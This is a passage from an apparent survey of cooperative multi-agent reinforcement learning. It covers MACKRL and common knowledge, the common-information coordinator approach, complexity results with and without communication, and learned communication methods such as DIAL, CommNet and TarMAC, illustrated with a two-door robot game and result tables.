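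Bavarian, Ghazi and colleagues proved in *The Optimality of Correlated Sampling* (2016) that no method can guarantee a lower probability of disagreement for every pair of distributions, although other methods do better for some special pairs. According to the survey *Communication for Generating Correlation* (2019), two parties that may also exchange messages can make this probability as small as they like.

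With 101 joint actions and chips of 0.01, Holenstein's method shuffles about 10,000 chips for every decision. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues therefore used the single shared number in their experiments. The single-number method also extends easily to more than two agents, whereas Schroeder de Witt describes the optimal method for larger groups as an open problem.

### The test with two payoff tables

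The first experiment used a game much like the two-door game. A coin flip determines which of two payoff tables, A or B, applies, and two agents each pick one of five actions. In some rounds both agents see the table, and a visible bit indicates that the table is common knowledge. In the other rounds, whether one agent sees the table is independent of whether its partner does. The experimenters varied how much of what the agents saw was common knowledge, but kept each agent's overall chance of seeing the table at 75%.

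They compared MACKRL with three other learners, over ten runs:

- Two independent agents, each with its own actor and critic, earned the same however much of their information was common knowledge.
- A joint policy that used only common knowledge improved steadily as there was more of it.
- A central controller that pooled both agents' observations did best overall, but it would need a channel between the agents when they act.

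MACKRL matched the independent agents when nothing was common knowledge. When everything the agents saw was common knowledge, it matched both the policy restricted to common knowledge and the central controller. In between, it did better than the independent agents and the restricted policy, but worse than the central controller.

The highest payoff is 1. In table A, the agents earn it if both pick action 1 or both pick action 5. In table B, they earn it if one picks action 1 and the other picks action 5. Agents that don't know which table applies can earn 0.5 on average. A policy that uses only common knowledge can earn between 0.5, when the agents have no common knowledge, and 0.875, when everything they see is common knowledge.

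But two separate agents can also earn 0.875, whatever share of their information is common knowledge. Agent 1 always picks action 1. Agent 2 picks 5 if it sees table B and 1 otherwise. They fail only when the table is B and agent 2 doesn't see it, which happens in 12.5% of rounds. The independent learners fell behind MACKRL because training didn't lead them to this plan. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the tree helps agents learn to coordinate, but it doesn't show that this game requires common knowledge.

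A second test added noise by flipping each agent's common-knowledge bit with some probability, so one agent could believe the table was common knowledge while the other did not. MACKRL's return fell gradually as this probability rose from 0 to 0.1. At 0.1, at least one of the two bits is wrong in 19% of rounds. Schroeder de Witt cautions that flipped bits differ from real sensor noise. Two robots that disagree about whether an object is there may coordinate much worse than two that disagree slightly about its position. The thesis leaves tests with noise in StarCraft to future work.

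### The StarCraft results

The 2019 paper also reports results on three SMAC maps. On 3m and 8m, a team of three or eight Marines fights the same number of enemy Marines and wins by concentrating its fire on one enemy at a time. On 2s3z, each side has two Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, and three Zealots, which fight at close range and do heavy damage to Stalkers. The team's Zealots have to decide when to attack the enemy's Stalkers and when to fall back to protect their own.

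Schroeder de Witt and colleagues ran each algorithm 20 times per map. The most informative comparison is with Central-V, which trains separate policies with the same kind of central critic and settings as MACKRL. MACKRL learned faster than Central-V and ended with a higher win rate on all three maps. It also learned faster than COMA and QMIX, and its final win rate was similar to QMIX's. QMIX had an advantage because, unlike MACKRL, it stores past battles and learns from them repeatedly.

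To test whether the pair controllers were using common knowledge, the experimenters tracked how often the controllers delegated on 2s3z. Early in training they rarely did, as expected when "delegate" is one of up to 101 options and the network starts with random weights. Later they mostly delegated when the pair had few enemies in its common knowledge, and chose joint actions when it had many. The exception was the 5% of cases with no enemies in the pair's common knowledge. The method was designed to produce this pattern, but the figures come from a single training run.

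These maps are now easy. Lee, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation*, trained agents only on recordings of past battles. With recordings of good play, their method earned average rewards of 20.0 on 3m, 20.0 on 8m and 20.1 on 2s3z, where a win is worth about 20. A method that simply imitated the recordings earned 20.0, 19.5 and 19.5. *HLSMAC* (2025) tested 21 algorithms on harder StarCraft scenarios built around military stratagems, and nearly 80% of the combinations of algorithm and scenario never won a battle. The evidence for MACKRL still consists mainly of the two-table game and three maps with at most eight units.

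### What the agents need

MACKRL works without messages only if four conditions hold.

All agents must have the same policy tree with the same weights. Schroeder de Witt points out that even different versions of the sensor-processing software could lead two agents to different conclusions about what they commonly know.

The agents must know the rule that determines who sees what, and their observations must follow it exactly. The thesis therefore guarantees that their choices match only in settings such as simulations and computer games. An agent whose sensor fails altogether could switch on a red light that the others can see, or the others could infer the fault after coordination has failed several times.

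They need a common seed if they choose actions at random.

Finally, the agents' fields of view must overlap enough. When a team is widely scattered, the pair controllers have almost no common knowledge to act on, and MACKRL reduces to a set of separate policies.

### Learning a common label

Some later methods try to do without a known visibility rule. In *Consensus Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Xu, Zhang and colleagues train a network to assign the same label to different agents' observations of the same state. Each agent then computes a label from its own observation, without communicating, and uses it as an extra input to its policy. *Hierarchical Consensus-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Robot Cooperation Tasks* (2024) applies the same idea to teams of robots.

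Such a label is only each agent's guess at what the others will compute. In a private round of the two-door game, a robot that didn't see the sign has no basis for a label that depends on it, so the robots can only be sure to share a label that contains no information about the doors. Learned labels can help when agents see different parts of the same situation, but they can't give an agent a fact it has no way to infer.

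### Shared randomness and identical agents

In recent work, Lee and colleagues study shared random numbers using a task in which two agents must choose opposite values, one +1 and the other −1. The training data contain (+1, −1) and (−1, +1) equally often. Agents that imitate these data with separate random numbers also produce (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), because neither can tell which of the two patterns the other is following. When both receive the same random signal, they follow the same pattern and almost always choose opposite values, without exchanging observations, actions or messages.

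The same random number is not enough if the agents are exact copies, since both would choose the same value. MACKRL solves this by giving its controllers the agents' identity numbers, which are common knowledge, so a joint action can assign a specific action to each agent. Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, study agents without such numbers. At every step, each agent draws and broadcasts its own random number, and these numbers determine the agents' ranking. Each agent takes account only of teammates ranked above it, so even agents with identical networks take on different roles.

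On the game of opposite choices, this method succeeded every time, while the deterministic methods stayed near 50%. After training with teams of four, it also worked with teams of two to eight in continuous movement tasks. But it did not carry over from two players with three options to three players with three options. It also needs a communication channel to broadcast a short message, whereas agents that agree on a seed beforehand do not.

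### Identical planners on synchronised beliefs

When agents see too little in common, they can use occasional messages to create common knowledge and then run the same planner on it. Ledford and Regli (2026) do this with an algorithm called D-TAC in *Cost of Structural Learning under Censored Feedback*. Their problem is a bandit, a task in which agents choose repeatedly among the same options and nothing else changes from round to round. Each option is a job that needs some minimum number of agents. A job always fails with too few agents and sometimes fails even with enough, so agents can't tell from one failure whether the group was too small. They must learn how many agents each job needs and then choose the most valuable set of jobs.

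Each agent has a copy of the same deterministic planner, which the paper calls a virtual coordinator. The planner uses the agent's beliefs, which include bounds on the group size each job needs and an estimate of each job's value. It returns a plan for the whole team, such as three agents for job 1 and two for job 4. The agents fill these places in the order of their identity numbers, so they don't have to negotiate who goes where. Before they start, they agree on the planner, the rule for filling places, the rules for merging their beliefs and the events that trigger a message.

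An agent broadcasts its beliefs and prompts the others to do the same when a job succeeds with a smaller group than the team thought possible, when repeated failures suggest that a job needs a larger group, and every 50 rounds regardless. All agents then merge the beliefs in the same way, so they get the same plan. Between these updates, they keep to the last agreed plan even if one of them has learned something new, because an agent that acted on private evidence immediately would leave its partners with too few agents to do the job.

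Ledford and Regli tested this with five agents and ten jobs over 10,000 rounds, and averaged 40 runs. They measured regret, the reward the team missed compared with one that knew everything from the start:

| Method | Messages | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Central controller | 100,000 | 4,500 |
| D-TAC | 4,303 | 13,700 |

D-TAC used about one twenty-third of the messages, but its regret was three times as high. Most of its messages were the regular updates every 50 rounds, because few new facts about group sizes emerged after the early learning. Agents that learned separately, without communicating, never reliably formed large enough groups, and their regret grew at a steady rate.

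D-TAC replaces MACKRL's overlapping fields of view with messages, and the experiments assume that every message arrives within the round. If one agent missed a broadcast, its planner would work from different beliefs than the others' and could send it to a job where they don't expect it. Ledford and Regli leave lost messages to future work, and they don't bound how much reward the decentralised version can lose.

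## What is the best use agents can make of shared information?

MACKRL's pair controllers either choose a joint action from common knowledge or leave each agent to decide alone. A team can often do better if its agents use their shared information to decide how each will use its private information. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) turned this idea into a general method, the common-information approach.

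The method splits each agent's history into the common information c, which all agents hold, and the private information pᵢ, the rest of agent i's history. A rule that all agents know in advance determines which data belong to which part. In a private round of the two-door game, what a robot reads on the sign is private information, even if both robots happen to read it.

### The coordinator and its prescriptions

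An imaginary coordinator sees only the common information and gives each agent i a prescription γᵢ, a function that names an action for every value that the agent's private information pᵢ could take. The agent applies this function to its actual private information and plays aᵢ = γᵢ(pᵢ). If the coordinator named a single action for each agent instead, the agents' private information would not be used.

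Suppose again that the robots can tell shared rounds from private ones. The common information then has three possible values: "shared round, left door open", "shared round, right door open" and "private round". In a shared round the robots have no private information, so a prescription is just an action, and the best pair of actions sends both robots to the open door for a reward of 10.

In a private round, a robot's private information is "left", "right" or nothing. A prescription names one of three actions for each of these, which makes 3³ = 27 prescriptions per robot and 27² = 729 pairs. The table compares three of these pairs, first for robots that read the sign half the time and then for robots with better eyesight:

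| Prescription for both robots | Average reward if each reads the sign 50% of the time | Average reward if each reads it 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Always wait | 5 | 5 |
| Go to the door you read; if you read nothing, go left | 2.5 | 9.03 |
| Go to the door you read; if you read nothing, wait | −1.25 | 8.09 |

At 50%, waiting is the best of all 729 pairs, and the whole game is worth 7.5, the same as the robots earned by choosing joint actions from common knowledge alone. At 95%, the robots use what they read under the best prescriptions, and the game is worth about 9.5. Robots that chose joint actions from common knowledge alone would still wait in every private round and earn 7.5.

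Mahajan and Mannan (2013) explain in *Decentralized stochastic control* that a single plan for the whole team can depend only on what every agent knows. If the plan specifies actions directly, the agents ignore their private information and generally lose reward. The plan therefore has to specify functions that map each agent's private information to its action.

The coordinator can do exactly as well as separate policies, because any policy that uses both c and pᵢ becomes a prescription once c is fixed, and any rule for choosing prescriptions gives each agent an ordinary policy. The coordinator also shortens the search. Each robot has five situations to plan for (two in shared rounds and three in private ones), so it has 3⁵ = 243 policies, and a direct search would compare 243² = 59,049 pairs. The coordinator solves each value of the common information separately, which takes 9 + 9 + 729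 = 747 comparisons.

### Why the agents need no real coordinator

The coordinator's choice depends only on the common information, so each agent can work it out for itself, just as MACKRL's agents each run the same pair controller. Each agent then applies its own prescription. Mahajan and Mannan call the coordinator fictitious because the agents can work out its choice themselves.

The agents must use the same calculation, including the same way to break ties. In private rounds at 95%, "if you read nothing, go right" is exactly as good as "if you read nothing, go left". If robot 1 chooses the left rule and robot 2 the right rule, they go to different doors whenever neither has read the sign.

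In a task with several steps, the agents also need to know the coordinator's earlier prescriptions, because the meaning of a past action depends on them. Nayyar and colleagues show that the agents can work these out step by step. Before the first step there is no common information, so every agent computes the same first prescriptions. Each agent then combines these with the information shared after the first step to compute the second prescriptions, and so on. This works only if the common information never shrinks, because agents that forgot some of it could no longer reconstruct the earlier prescriptions.

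### Planning over several steps

A single agent that sees only part of the state can replace its history with a belief, which gives a probability for each state. Teammates can't simply do this separately, because their beliefs differ and a belief about the state doesn't tell an agent what its teammates will do. But they can all derive the same belief from their common information, and the same prescriptions, which map each agent's private information to an action.

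This makes the team's problem an ordinary problem for one agent with partial sight (a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP). The coordinator is the single agent. What it can't see is the state of the environment and everyone's private information. Its action is a set of prescriptions, and its observation is whatever the agents share next. If b is its belief about the hidden part at step t, the best achievable future reward is

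Vₜ(b) = max over (γ₁, …, γₙ) of E[R + Vₜ₊₁(b′) | b, γ₁, …, γₙ]

where b′ is the belief after the agents have acted and shared. Working backwards from the last step gives the best prescriptions for every belief.

Mahajan and Mannan give an example of two devices that send packets over the same channel. Each device stores at most one packet and sees only its own store. A transmission succeeds only if the other device stays silent and the channel is idle. Both devices see who transmitted at the previous step and, if anyone did, whether the channel was busy. A device without a packet can't transmit, so a prescription only specifies whether the device should transmit if it has one. There are therefore four possible pairs of prescriptions at each step.

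If a device had permission to transmit and stayed silent, both devices know that its store was empty. If both transmitted, both know that their stores are still full. In one version, a success earns a reward of 1, each attempt carries a penalty of 0.3, and the channel keeps its state from one step to the next with probability 0.75. Under the best plan, neither device transmits if they saw a busy channel one step earlier. Otherwise, only the device more likely to have a packet may transmit. With a penalty of 0.1, the best plan sometimes lets both transmit.

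Improving one agent's policy at a time while the others stay fixed is simpler, but Mahajan and Mannan note that the result can be arbitrarily far from the best one. The independently trained robots that learned to wait in shared rounds were stuck in this way, and would still be stuck if the reward for going together were 1,000. The coordinator avoids this by changing both prescriptions at once.

The drawback is that each step requires a search over functions. After five steps without sharing, an agent with three actions and two possible observations per step has 3³² possible prescriptions, which are the rules counted in section one. If the agents instead share everything with a delay of one step, only the newest observation is private, and each agent has 3² = 9 prescriptions.

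### How hard planning is with and without communication

Section one compared the worst-case cost of planning for one agent and for a team that can't communicate. If the team can share everything freely and instantly, the cost falls to that of one agent with partial sight (all these results are for tasks with a finite horizon):

| Who decides | Complexity of finding the best policy |
|---|---|
| One agent that sees the state | P-complete (polynomial time) |
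| One agent that sees part of the state | PSPACE-complete (exponential time with known methods) |
| A team that shares all observations freely and instantly | PSPACE-complete |
| A team that can't communicate (a Dec-POMDP) | NEXP-complete (probably doubly exponential time) |

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved the last of these for any fixed number of agents, two or more. Unlike the other results, it definitely rules out a polynomial-time algorithm. According to *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026), finding even an approximately optimal policy is just as hard.

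The proof turns a puzzle into a game for two agents. The puzzle provides types of square tile, with rules about which types may lie next to each other, and asks whether they can fill an n × n grid. In the game, chance draws two squares of the grid and shows one to each agent, bit by bit. Each agent then names a tile type for its square. The team loses a point if both agents have the same square and name different types, or if their squares are neighbours and the types don't fit. (A further rule fixes the type in one corner.)

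Neither agent knows which square the other has, so to succeed on every draw, both must follow the same valid tiling of the entire grid. Drawing two squares from a 1,024 × 1,024 grid takes only 40 steps, but a policy has to specify a tile type for each of 1,048,576 squares. If the agents could tell each other their squares, they would only need to pick two types that fit those squares from the list of allowed pairs.

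Bernstein and colleagues show that the problem stays NEXP-complete for three or more agents even when the agents' observations together reveal the whole state. Their argument adds a third agent that sees the state but has only one action, so it can neither influence the game nor tell anyone what it sees.

When messages are free and instant, agents do at least as well by sharing everything they observe as by sharing only part of it. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011) proves that the team's problem is then PSPACE-complete, the same as for a single agent with partial observability. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the jump from PSPACE to NEXP to the lack of a common belief, which agents would regain if a channel made all their observations public.

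The two-door game shrinks in the same way. If the robots share what they read before they move, they have no private information left, so the coordinator chooses among 9 joint actions instead of 729 pairs of prescriptions. In a private round, at least one robot reads the sign with probability 0.75, and the robots earn 10. Otherwise they wait and earn 5, so the average is 8.75. The whole game is worth 9.375.

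Communication may not make planning easier when sending messages reduces the team's reward. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) studied several restricted classes of team problems, some solvable in polynomial time, and found that adding direct or indirect communication did not change the worst-case complexity of any of them. The agents also have to plan when to send messages, and if the reduction in reward is large enough, they may have to act without communicating.

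### When sharing makes planning feasible

Even when agents share everything, the team's problem still takes exponential time to solve, partly because the histories keep growing. Liu and Zhang (2023) prove in *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* that if agents remember everything, sharing only moves this growth from the private information to the common information. For two agents with three actions and two observations each, there are at least 36⁹ (about 10¹⁴) combinations of common and private information by the tenth step.

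Liu and Zhang's solution is to drop old common information. This is safe if recent observations reveal enough about the state, a condition they call γ-observability. For any two beliefs about the state, the resulting probabilities of the team's next observations must differ by at least γ times as much as the beliefs do. For example, a sensor that shows the true state with probability γ and otherwise shows nothing meets the condition. In the private rounds of the two-door game, γ is 0.75, the probability that at least one robot reads the sign. The condition applies to the agents' joint observations, so an individual agent may see very little.

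Under this condition, Liu and Zhang's algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time for several patterns of sharing. One is sharing everything with a one-step delay. In another, agent 2 sees agent 1's observations immediately, while its own reach agent 1 a few steps late. If the algorithm has to learn the environment from experience, the time and the number of samples it needs are both at most about

(AO)^(C γ⁻⁴ log(SHO/(γε)))

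A and O are the numbers of joint actions and joint observations, S is the number of states, H is the horizon, ε is the permitted error and C is a constant. "Quasi-polynomial" here means that the exponent grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. This is much slower than exponential growth: for n = 1,024, n raised to the power log₂ n is about 10³⁰, whereas 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰⁸.

These bounds are still far too large to predict running times. If γ falls from 0.75 to 0.25, the factor γ⁻⁴ in the exponent rises from about 3 to 256. The bounds do establish which conditions matter. Liu and Zhang show that the problem stays PSPACE-hard if the agents lack either informative observations or suitable sharing, even if they have the other.

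Their method also requires that the common belief doesn't depend on the agents' earlier policies. Sharing all past observations and actions satisfies this, because the agents can then compute the belief without knowing those policies. Sharing only actions usually doesn't. For example, if robot 2 sees robot 1 go left, it can conclude that robot 1 read "left" only if it knows that robot 1 doesn't also go left after reading nothing.

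Another limitation is that the general result promises only an approximate equilibrium, in which no agent can gain much by changing its policy alone. Two robots that always wait in shared rounds are in equilibrium. To find the best team policy, the algorithm must choose the best combination of prescriptions at each step, and this is NP-hard even for two agents. Liu and Zhang identify three structures that make it manageable:

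- Only one agent at a time influences the state, and the reward is a sum of separate parts for the agents.
- The agents form a ranking in which each one's private information includes that of everyone below it.
- Each agent has its own part of the state, with its own observations, and contributes its own part of the reward.

These structures let the algorithm optimise the agents separately or one after another. The private rounds of the two-door game have none of these structures, because the robots' rewards depend on each other and either robot may be the one that read the sign. An exhaustive search is still easy, because there are only 729 pairs.

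### When agents can learn what to share

In the settings described so far, a fixed rule determines what the agents share. *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures* (Liu, You and Zhang, 2026) lets the agents choose. At each step, every agent first decides which parts of its private information to share with all the others, with a penalty for sharing, and then acts. Splitting each step into a sharing step and an acting step turns the problem into a Dec-POMDP with twice the horizon.

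Whether the agents can solve the problem efficiently depends on its information structure, meaning who knows what and when. The structure is quasi-classical if an agent whose choice depends on an earlier agent's action also knows what that earlier agent knew when it acted. Suppose robot 1 moves first and robot 2 sees the move but not what robot 1 read. The structure is not quasi-classical, because robot 1 has influenced what robot 2 knows without sharing its own information. It would become quasi-classical if robot 1 also shared what it had read.

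Liu and colleagues prove quasi-polynomial bounds on time and samples for several patterns of sharing, under these conditions:

- The structure is quasi-classical before the agents send any extra messages. Otherwise the problem is PSPACE-hard in general, because messages may be too expensive to repair the structure.
- The agents' joint observations are informative in the sense of γ-observability.
- Agents decide what to share from the common information alone. They may share private data, but the data must not influence the choice. If it did, the choice itself could carry a hidden signal, and finding the best policy would be NP-hard.
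- No agent bases its choices on past actions that had no effect on the state. Sharing such an action can make it matter to others, which can break the quasi-classical structure.
- If we leave out any one agent, the others' joint observations still distinguish any two different beliefs about the state. Otherwise an agent could influence the state without the others being able to notice.
- The choice of prescriptions at each acting step is solvable in polynomial time, for example because of one of the structures above.

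The condition on deciding what to share rules out much of how people communicate. A robot can't decide to speak up because it has read the sign. It has to follow a rule such as "in private rounds, share whatever you read", which may also mean incurring the messaging penalty to report that it read nothing.

Liu and colleagues tested their algorithm on Dec-Tiger and on a small grid world, Grid3x3, with 20 random seeds for each setting. The agents always shared everything with a one-step delay and could pay to share more immediately. The table gives the average total reward minus the cost of sharing:

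| Task | No extra sharing | Cost 0.1 per item | Cost 0.05 | Cost 0.01 | Everything shared for free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger, 10 steps | 3.31 | 3.37 | 3.51 | 3.69 | 3.87 |
| Grid, 4 steps | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Grid, 10 steps | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 1.03 | 0.15 |

In Dec-Tiger, agents earned higher rewards when the penalty for sharing was lower, as expected. But in the ten-step grid task, they did worst when they shared everything without penalty. Extra information can't lower the best achievable reward, because agents can always ignore it. The learning algorithm must therefore have failed to find a good policy, possibly because the common information had too many values to learn about.

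### Adding to the common information

A team can gain more by adding to its common information than by making better use of what it has. One way to add to it is to send messages, which requires a channel and an agreed meaning for each message. In the original two-door game, the best prescriptions earn 7.5 without messages, and free messages raise this to 9.375.

The other way is to act where teammates can see it. Nayyar and colleagues treat this as a special case in which the agents share only their past actions. Suppose the coordinator's prescription for robot 1 is to go left if it read "left", go right if it read "right" and otherwise wait. If robot 2 can watch before it moves, robot 1's first step to the left makes it common information that the left door is open. Robot 2 can interpret the step correctly only because it knows robot 1's prescription, and it has to wait instead of moving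 at the same time. The Bayesian Action Decoder, which a later section explains, trains agents to use prescriptions in this way.

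## How do agents learn what to say?

With free messages, the robots in the two-door game can earn 9.375 on average, as much as a central controller that sees what both robots see. They can do this by each sending "left", "right" or "nothing seen" before moving. If either robot read the sign, both go to the open door, and otherwise both wait. They don't need to know which kind of round they are in. Without messages, robots that can't tell the kinds of round apart earn at most 6.25.

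A designer could write this code by hand, since there are only three things to report. In larger tasks it is often unclear what is worth reporting, so researchers let agents learn their messages from the shared reward. The symbols start out with no meaning. Even in the two-door game, three symbols can stand for the three reports in six ways (3 × 2 × 1). All six work equally well, but each robot has to learn which one its partner uses.

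### Why the first useful message is hard to find

Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a useful message brings a reward only if the receiver interprets it correctly, and that otherwise the sender learns not to send it again. As long as the messages carry no information, the receiver also gains nothing by paying attention to them.

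Suppose the robots have learned to wait together in private rounds, which earns 5. Robot 1 reads "left", happens to send the symbol X and goes left. Robot 2 has no reason to react to X, so it waits, and the team loses 10. If robot 2 goes left after X while robot 1 sends its symbols at random and waits, the team also loses 10. The robots benefit only when robot 1 sends X after reading "left" and goes left, and robot 2 goes left on receiving X. Random exploration rarely produces all three behaviours at once.

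### RIAL and DIAL

Foerster and colleagues proposed two ways of learning messages. The first, reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), treats a message as another action. Each agent has a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step and uses Q-learning to estimate separate values for the agent's ordinary actions and its messages. The agent picks the action and message with the highest values, apart from occasional random choices. In the two-door game the network would need 3 + 3 = 6 outputs, instead of 9 to cover every combination of action and message. RIAL does not train on stored past episodes, because the partner's behaviour has changed since they were recorded.

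The second method, differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), relies on centralised training. During training, an agent sends a real number directly from its network into the receiver's network. The receiver's error in estimating the reward gives a gradient showing how a slightly larger or smaller message would have changed that error. The training algorithm passes this gradient back through the channel to adjust the sender's weights.

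A small game from the same paper shows why this helps. Agent 1 sees a random bit s₁, and agent 2 sees a random bit s₂. Agent 1 sends a message, and agent 2 then chooses an action a₂, either 1 or 2. The reward is +1 if s₁ + s₂ + a₂ is even and −1 if it is odd, so agent 2 needs to know s₁. As long as agent 2's actions don't depend on the message, every message earns 0 on average, so the sender has no reason under RIAL to prefer any message.

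With DIAL, a small accidental bias in the receiver's network is enough to start the learning. Suppose a larger message raises agent 2's estimate for the action that makes s₂ + a₂ even and lowers its estimate for the other action. If s₁ = 0, the first action earns +1 and the second −1, so a larger message would have made the estimate more accurate, whichever action agent 2 took. If s₁ = 1, the rewards are reversed, and a smaller message would have made it more accurate. The gradient therefore pushes the sender to send larger numbers for 0 and smaller ones for 1. Once the messages carry some information, training also strengthens the receiver's response to them.

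The real channel carries only bits, so DIAL has to prepare the sender for this restriction. It treats the sender's output m differently in the two phases:

- In training, the receiver gets logistic(m + noise), where the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 in most experiments. The logistic function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
- In execution, the receiver gets 1 if m is above 0, and 0 otherwise.

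With this noise, an output of 0.5 typically arrives as anything from about 0.2 to 0.9, so the receiver can't rely on it. An output of 10 arrives above 0.98 even if the noise lowers it by three standard deviations. The sender therefore learns to use large positive or negative numbers, which keep their meaning when the channel reduces them to one bit. Foerster and colleagues found the noise essential for successful training.

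### The switch riddle

Their first test was a version of a well-known riddle. A warden keeps several prisoners in separate cells and each day takes one of them, chosen at random, to a room with a light bulb. The prisoner sees whether the light is on and can switch it on or off, leaving a one-bit message for the next visitor. He can also announce that every prisoner has visited the room. The team earns 1 if he is right, −1 if he is wrong, and 0 if nobody makes an announcement before time runs out.

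With three prisoners, the game lasts six days, and all three visit the room in 74% of games. A team that ignores the bulb can make the announcement on the last day, which earns 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48 on average. To do better, the prisoners need a code that uses the bulb. In the code that DIAL found, the bulb shows from the second day on whether one or two different prisoners have visited. A prisoner who enters for the first time and finds the signal for two knows that he is the third.

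Foerster and colleagues trained RIAL and DIAL with and without parameter sharing. With three prisoners, all four versions found an optimal policy within 5,000 episodes, and DIAL with shared parameters was the fastest. DIAL with shared parameters also did best with four prisoners and ten days, where a single agent has 4⁸⁸⁵⁷² possible policies. Without sharing, DIAL did about as well as RIAL, and RIAL could not beat a team without messages.

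Sharing weights mattered so much partly because the bulb doesn't show who set it. If one prisoner used "on" to mean two visitors and another used it to mean one, the next visitor could not interpret the light. The group's earlier paper, *Learning to Communicate to Solve Riddles with Deep Distributed Recurrent Q-Networks* (2016), also found that shared weights were key in this riddle.

RIAL failed to learn a task that required longer messages. Two agents each saw a handwritten digit and had to guess the other's digit after five steps. They could send one bit per step, but the last bit arrived too late to use, so each agent had four bits to identify one of ten digits. DIAL learned a binary code for the digits.

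### CommNet

Agents can also send each other whole vectors of real numbers. In *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus, 2016), the network CommNet gives each agent j a hidden state zⱼ, a vector in which the network summarises what the agent has seen. The agents then go through one or more rounds of communication before they act. In each round, every agent updates its hidden state and receives the average of the others' new states:

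zⱼ′ = f(zⱼ, cⱼ)

cⱼ′ = (1/(J − 1)) × Σ zₖ′, summed over all agents k other than j

J is the number of agents, cⱼ is the average that agent j received in the previous round (zero at the start), and all agents use the same network f. Every step is differentiable, so training can adjust an agent's messages according to how they affect the actions of all the others. The average is the same size however many agents there are, so agents can join or leave the team while it is working.

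Sukhbaatar and colleagues first tested CommNet on a lever game. In each round, five agents are drawn at random from a pool of 500, and each pulls one of five levers. The reward is proportional to the number of different levers pulled, and each agent sees only its own identity number. CommNet agents pulled 94% of the levers after reinforcement learning, and 99% after training on the right answers. They appear to have solved the game by sending their identity numbers and working out their rank in the group. Agents without communication pulled 59%, which is a weak baseline because five agents choosing at random would pull 67% on average.

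The traffic junction task is a more demanding test and has since become a standard benchmark. Up to ten cars follow fixed routes through a crossing, and each can only drive on or brake. A car sees the 3 × 3 squares around it but can send messages to all the others, and a run fails if any two cars collide. With the simplest type of network, cars controlled independently failed in 20.6% of runs and CommNet cars in 2.2%. The advantage was much smaller on a harder map with four connected junctions, where independent cars failed in 26.9% of runs and CommNet cars in 22.5%.

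Most of the vectors the cars sent were close to zero. Sukhbaatar and colleagues suggest that this may be because the cars share a channel, on which nobody can understand anything if everyone talks at once. Each car receives the average of the others' vectors, which also hides who sent what. If one car in twenty has an urgent warning, its vector makes up only a nineteenth of the average that each of the others receives.

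### The shared message-generation module

The methods in this section all work best, or only work, when the agents use one network to produce their messages. If hᵢ is the action-observation history of agent i, its message is

mᵢ = f(hᵢ)

where f, the message-generation module, has the same weights for every agent. Two agents with the same history would therefore send the same message (unless f also receives their identity numbers).

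When the robots share f, they all use the same code, so a robot that reads "left" sends exactly what its partner would have sent after reading the same word. In a team of ten, each receiver then has to learn to interpret one code, rather than the nine it could face if each robot had its own module.

A receiver that knows f can in principle work out which histories would have produced the message it received. The receiver's part of the network still has to learn to do this during training, because f only determines what the agents send. A later section covers agents that each have their own module.

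### TarMAC

In CommNet every message counts equally. TarMAC, short for targeted multi-agent communication, lets the weight of a message depend on both the sender and the receiver. Das, Gervet and colleagues (2018), in *TarMAC*, built it on attention, the mechanism that language models use to decide which earlier words matter for the next one. Each agent i broadcasts two vectors: a key kᵢ, which indicates whom the message could be useful to, and a value vᵢ, which is its content. Each receiver j produces a query qⱼ, which indicates what it is looking for. The weight that receiver j gives to the message from agent i is

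αⱼᵢ = exp(qⱼ · kᵢ / √d) / Σ exp(qⱼ · kₗ / √d), summed over all agents l

where d is the length of the keys. The receiver then takes the weighted average of the values, cⱼ = Σ αⱼᵢ vᵢ, and uses it as input at its next step.

In one experiment, four agents search a large picture for shapes of given colours. Agent 2 passes over a blue area while agent 4 is looking for blue, and agent 4 immediately gives more weight to agent 2's messages. Suppose agent 4's q · k / √d is 2 for agent 2's key and 0 for the other three keys, including its own. The weights are then 0.71 for agent 2 and about 0.10 for each of the others, so agent 4 mostly receives what agent 2 sent, which probably includes agent 2's position.

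The agents can repeat this exchange before they act. On the traffic junction, this made more difference than attention alone. The table shows the share of runs without a collision:

| Method | One junction, up to 5 cars | Four junctions, up to 20 cars |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 84.9% | 74.1% |
| CommNet | 99.7% | 78.9% |
| TarMAC, one round of messages | 99.9% | 84.6% |
| TarMAC, two rounds of messages | 99.9% | 97.1% |

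A third round brought no further gain. Shrinking each value from 64 numbers to one hardly lowered the success rate, so reacting to each other's messages helped the cars more than sending longer ones.

Attention helps less when all agents need the same information. When all four agents in the picture task were looking for red, TarMAC and a version that averaged the messages both succeeded in 89.5% of runs on the larger map. When the agents had different targets, TarMAC succeeded in 85.8% and the averaging version in 82.4%, a difference not much larger than the uncertainty in the results.

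In TarMAC, every message goes to every agent, and weights determine how much of it each receiver uses, so the method does not reduce the amount of data sent. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) describes TarMAC as a method in which agents choose whom to communicate with, but no agent names a recipient. Wittner adds that the weights take a lot of computation, since every agent needs one for every message. That makes 400 weights per round for 20 agents and 10,000 for 100.

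### Learning how precise a message should be

CommNet and TarMAC send real numbers, usually with 32 bits each. A recent method lets agents learn how many bits a message needs. Kapoor, Bhisikar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Say and How Precisely*, extended an existing technique called differentiable discrete communication learning (DDCL). It works in three steps:

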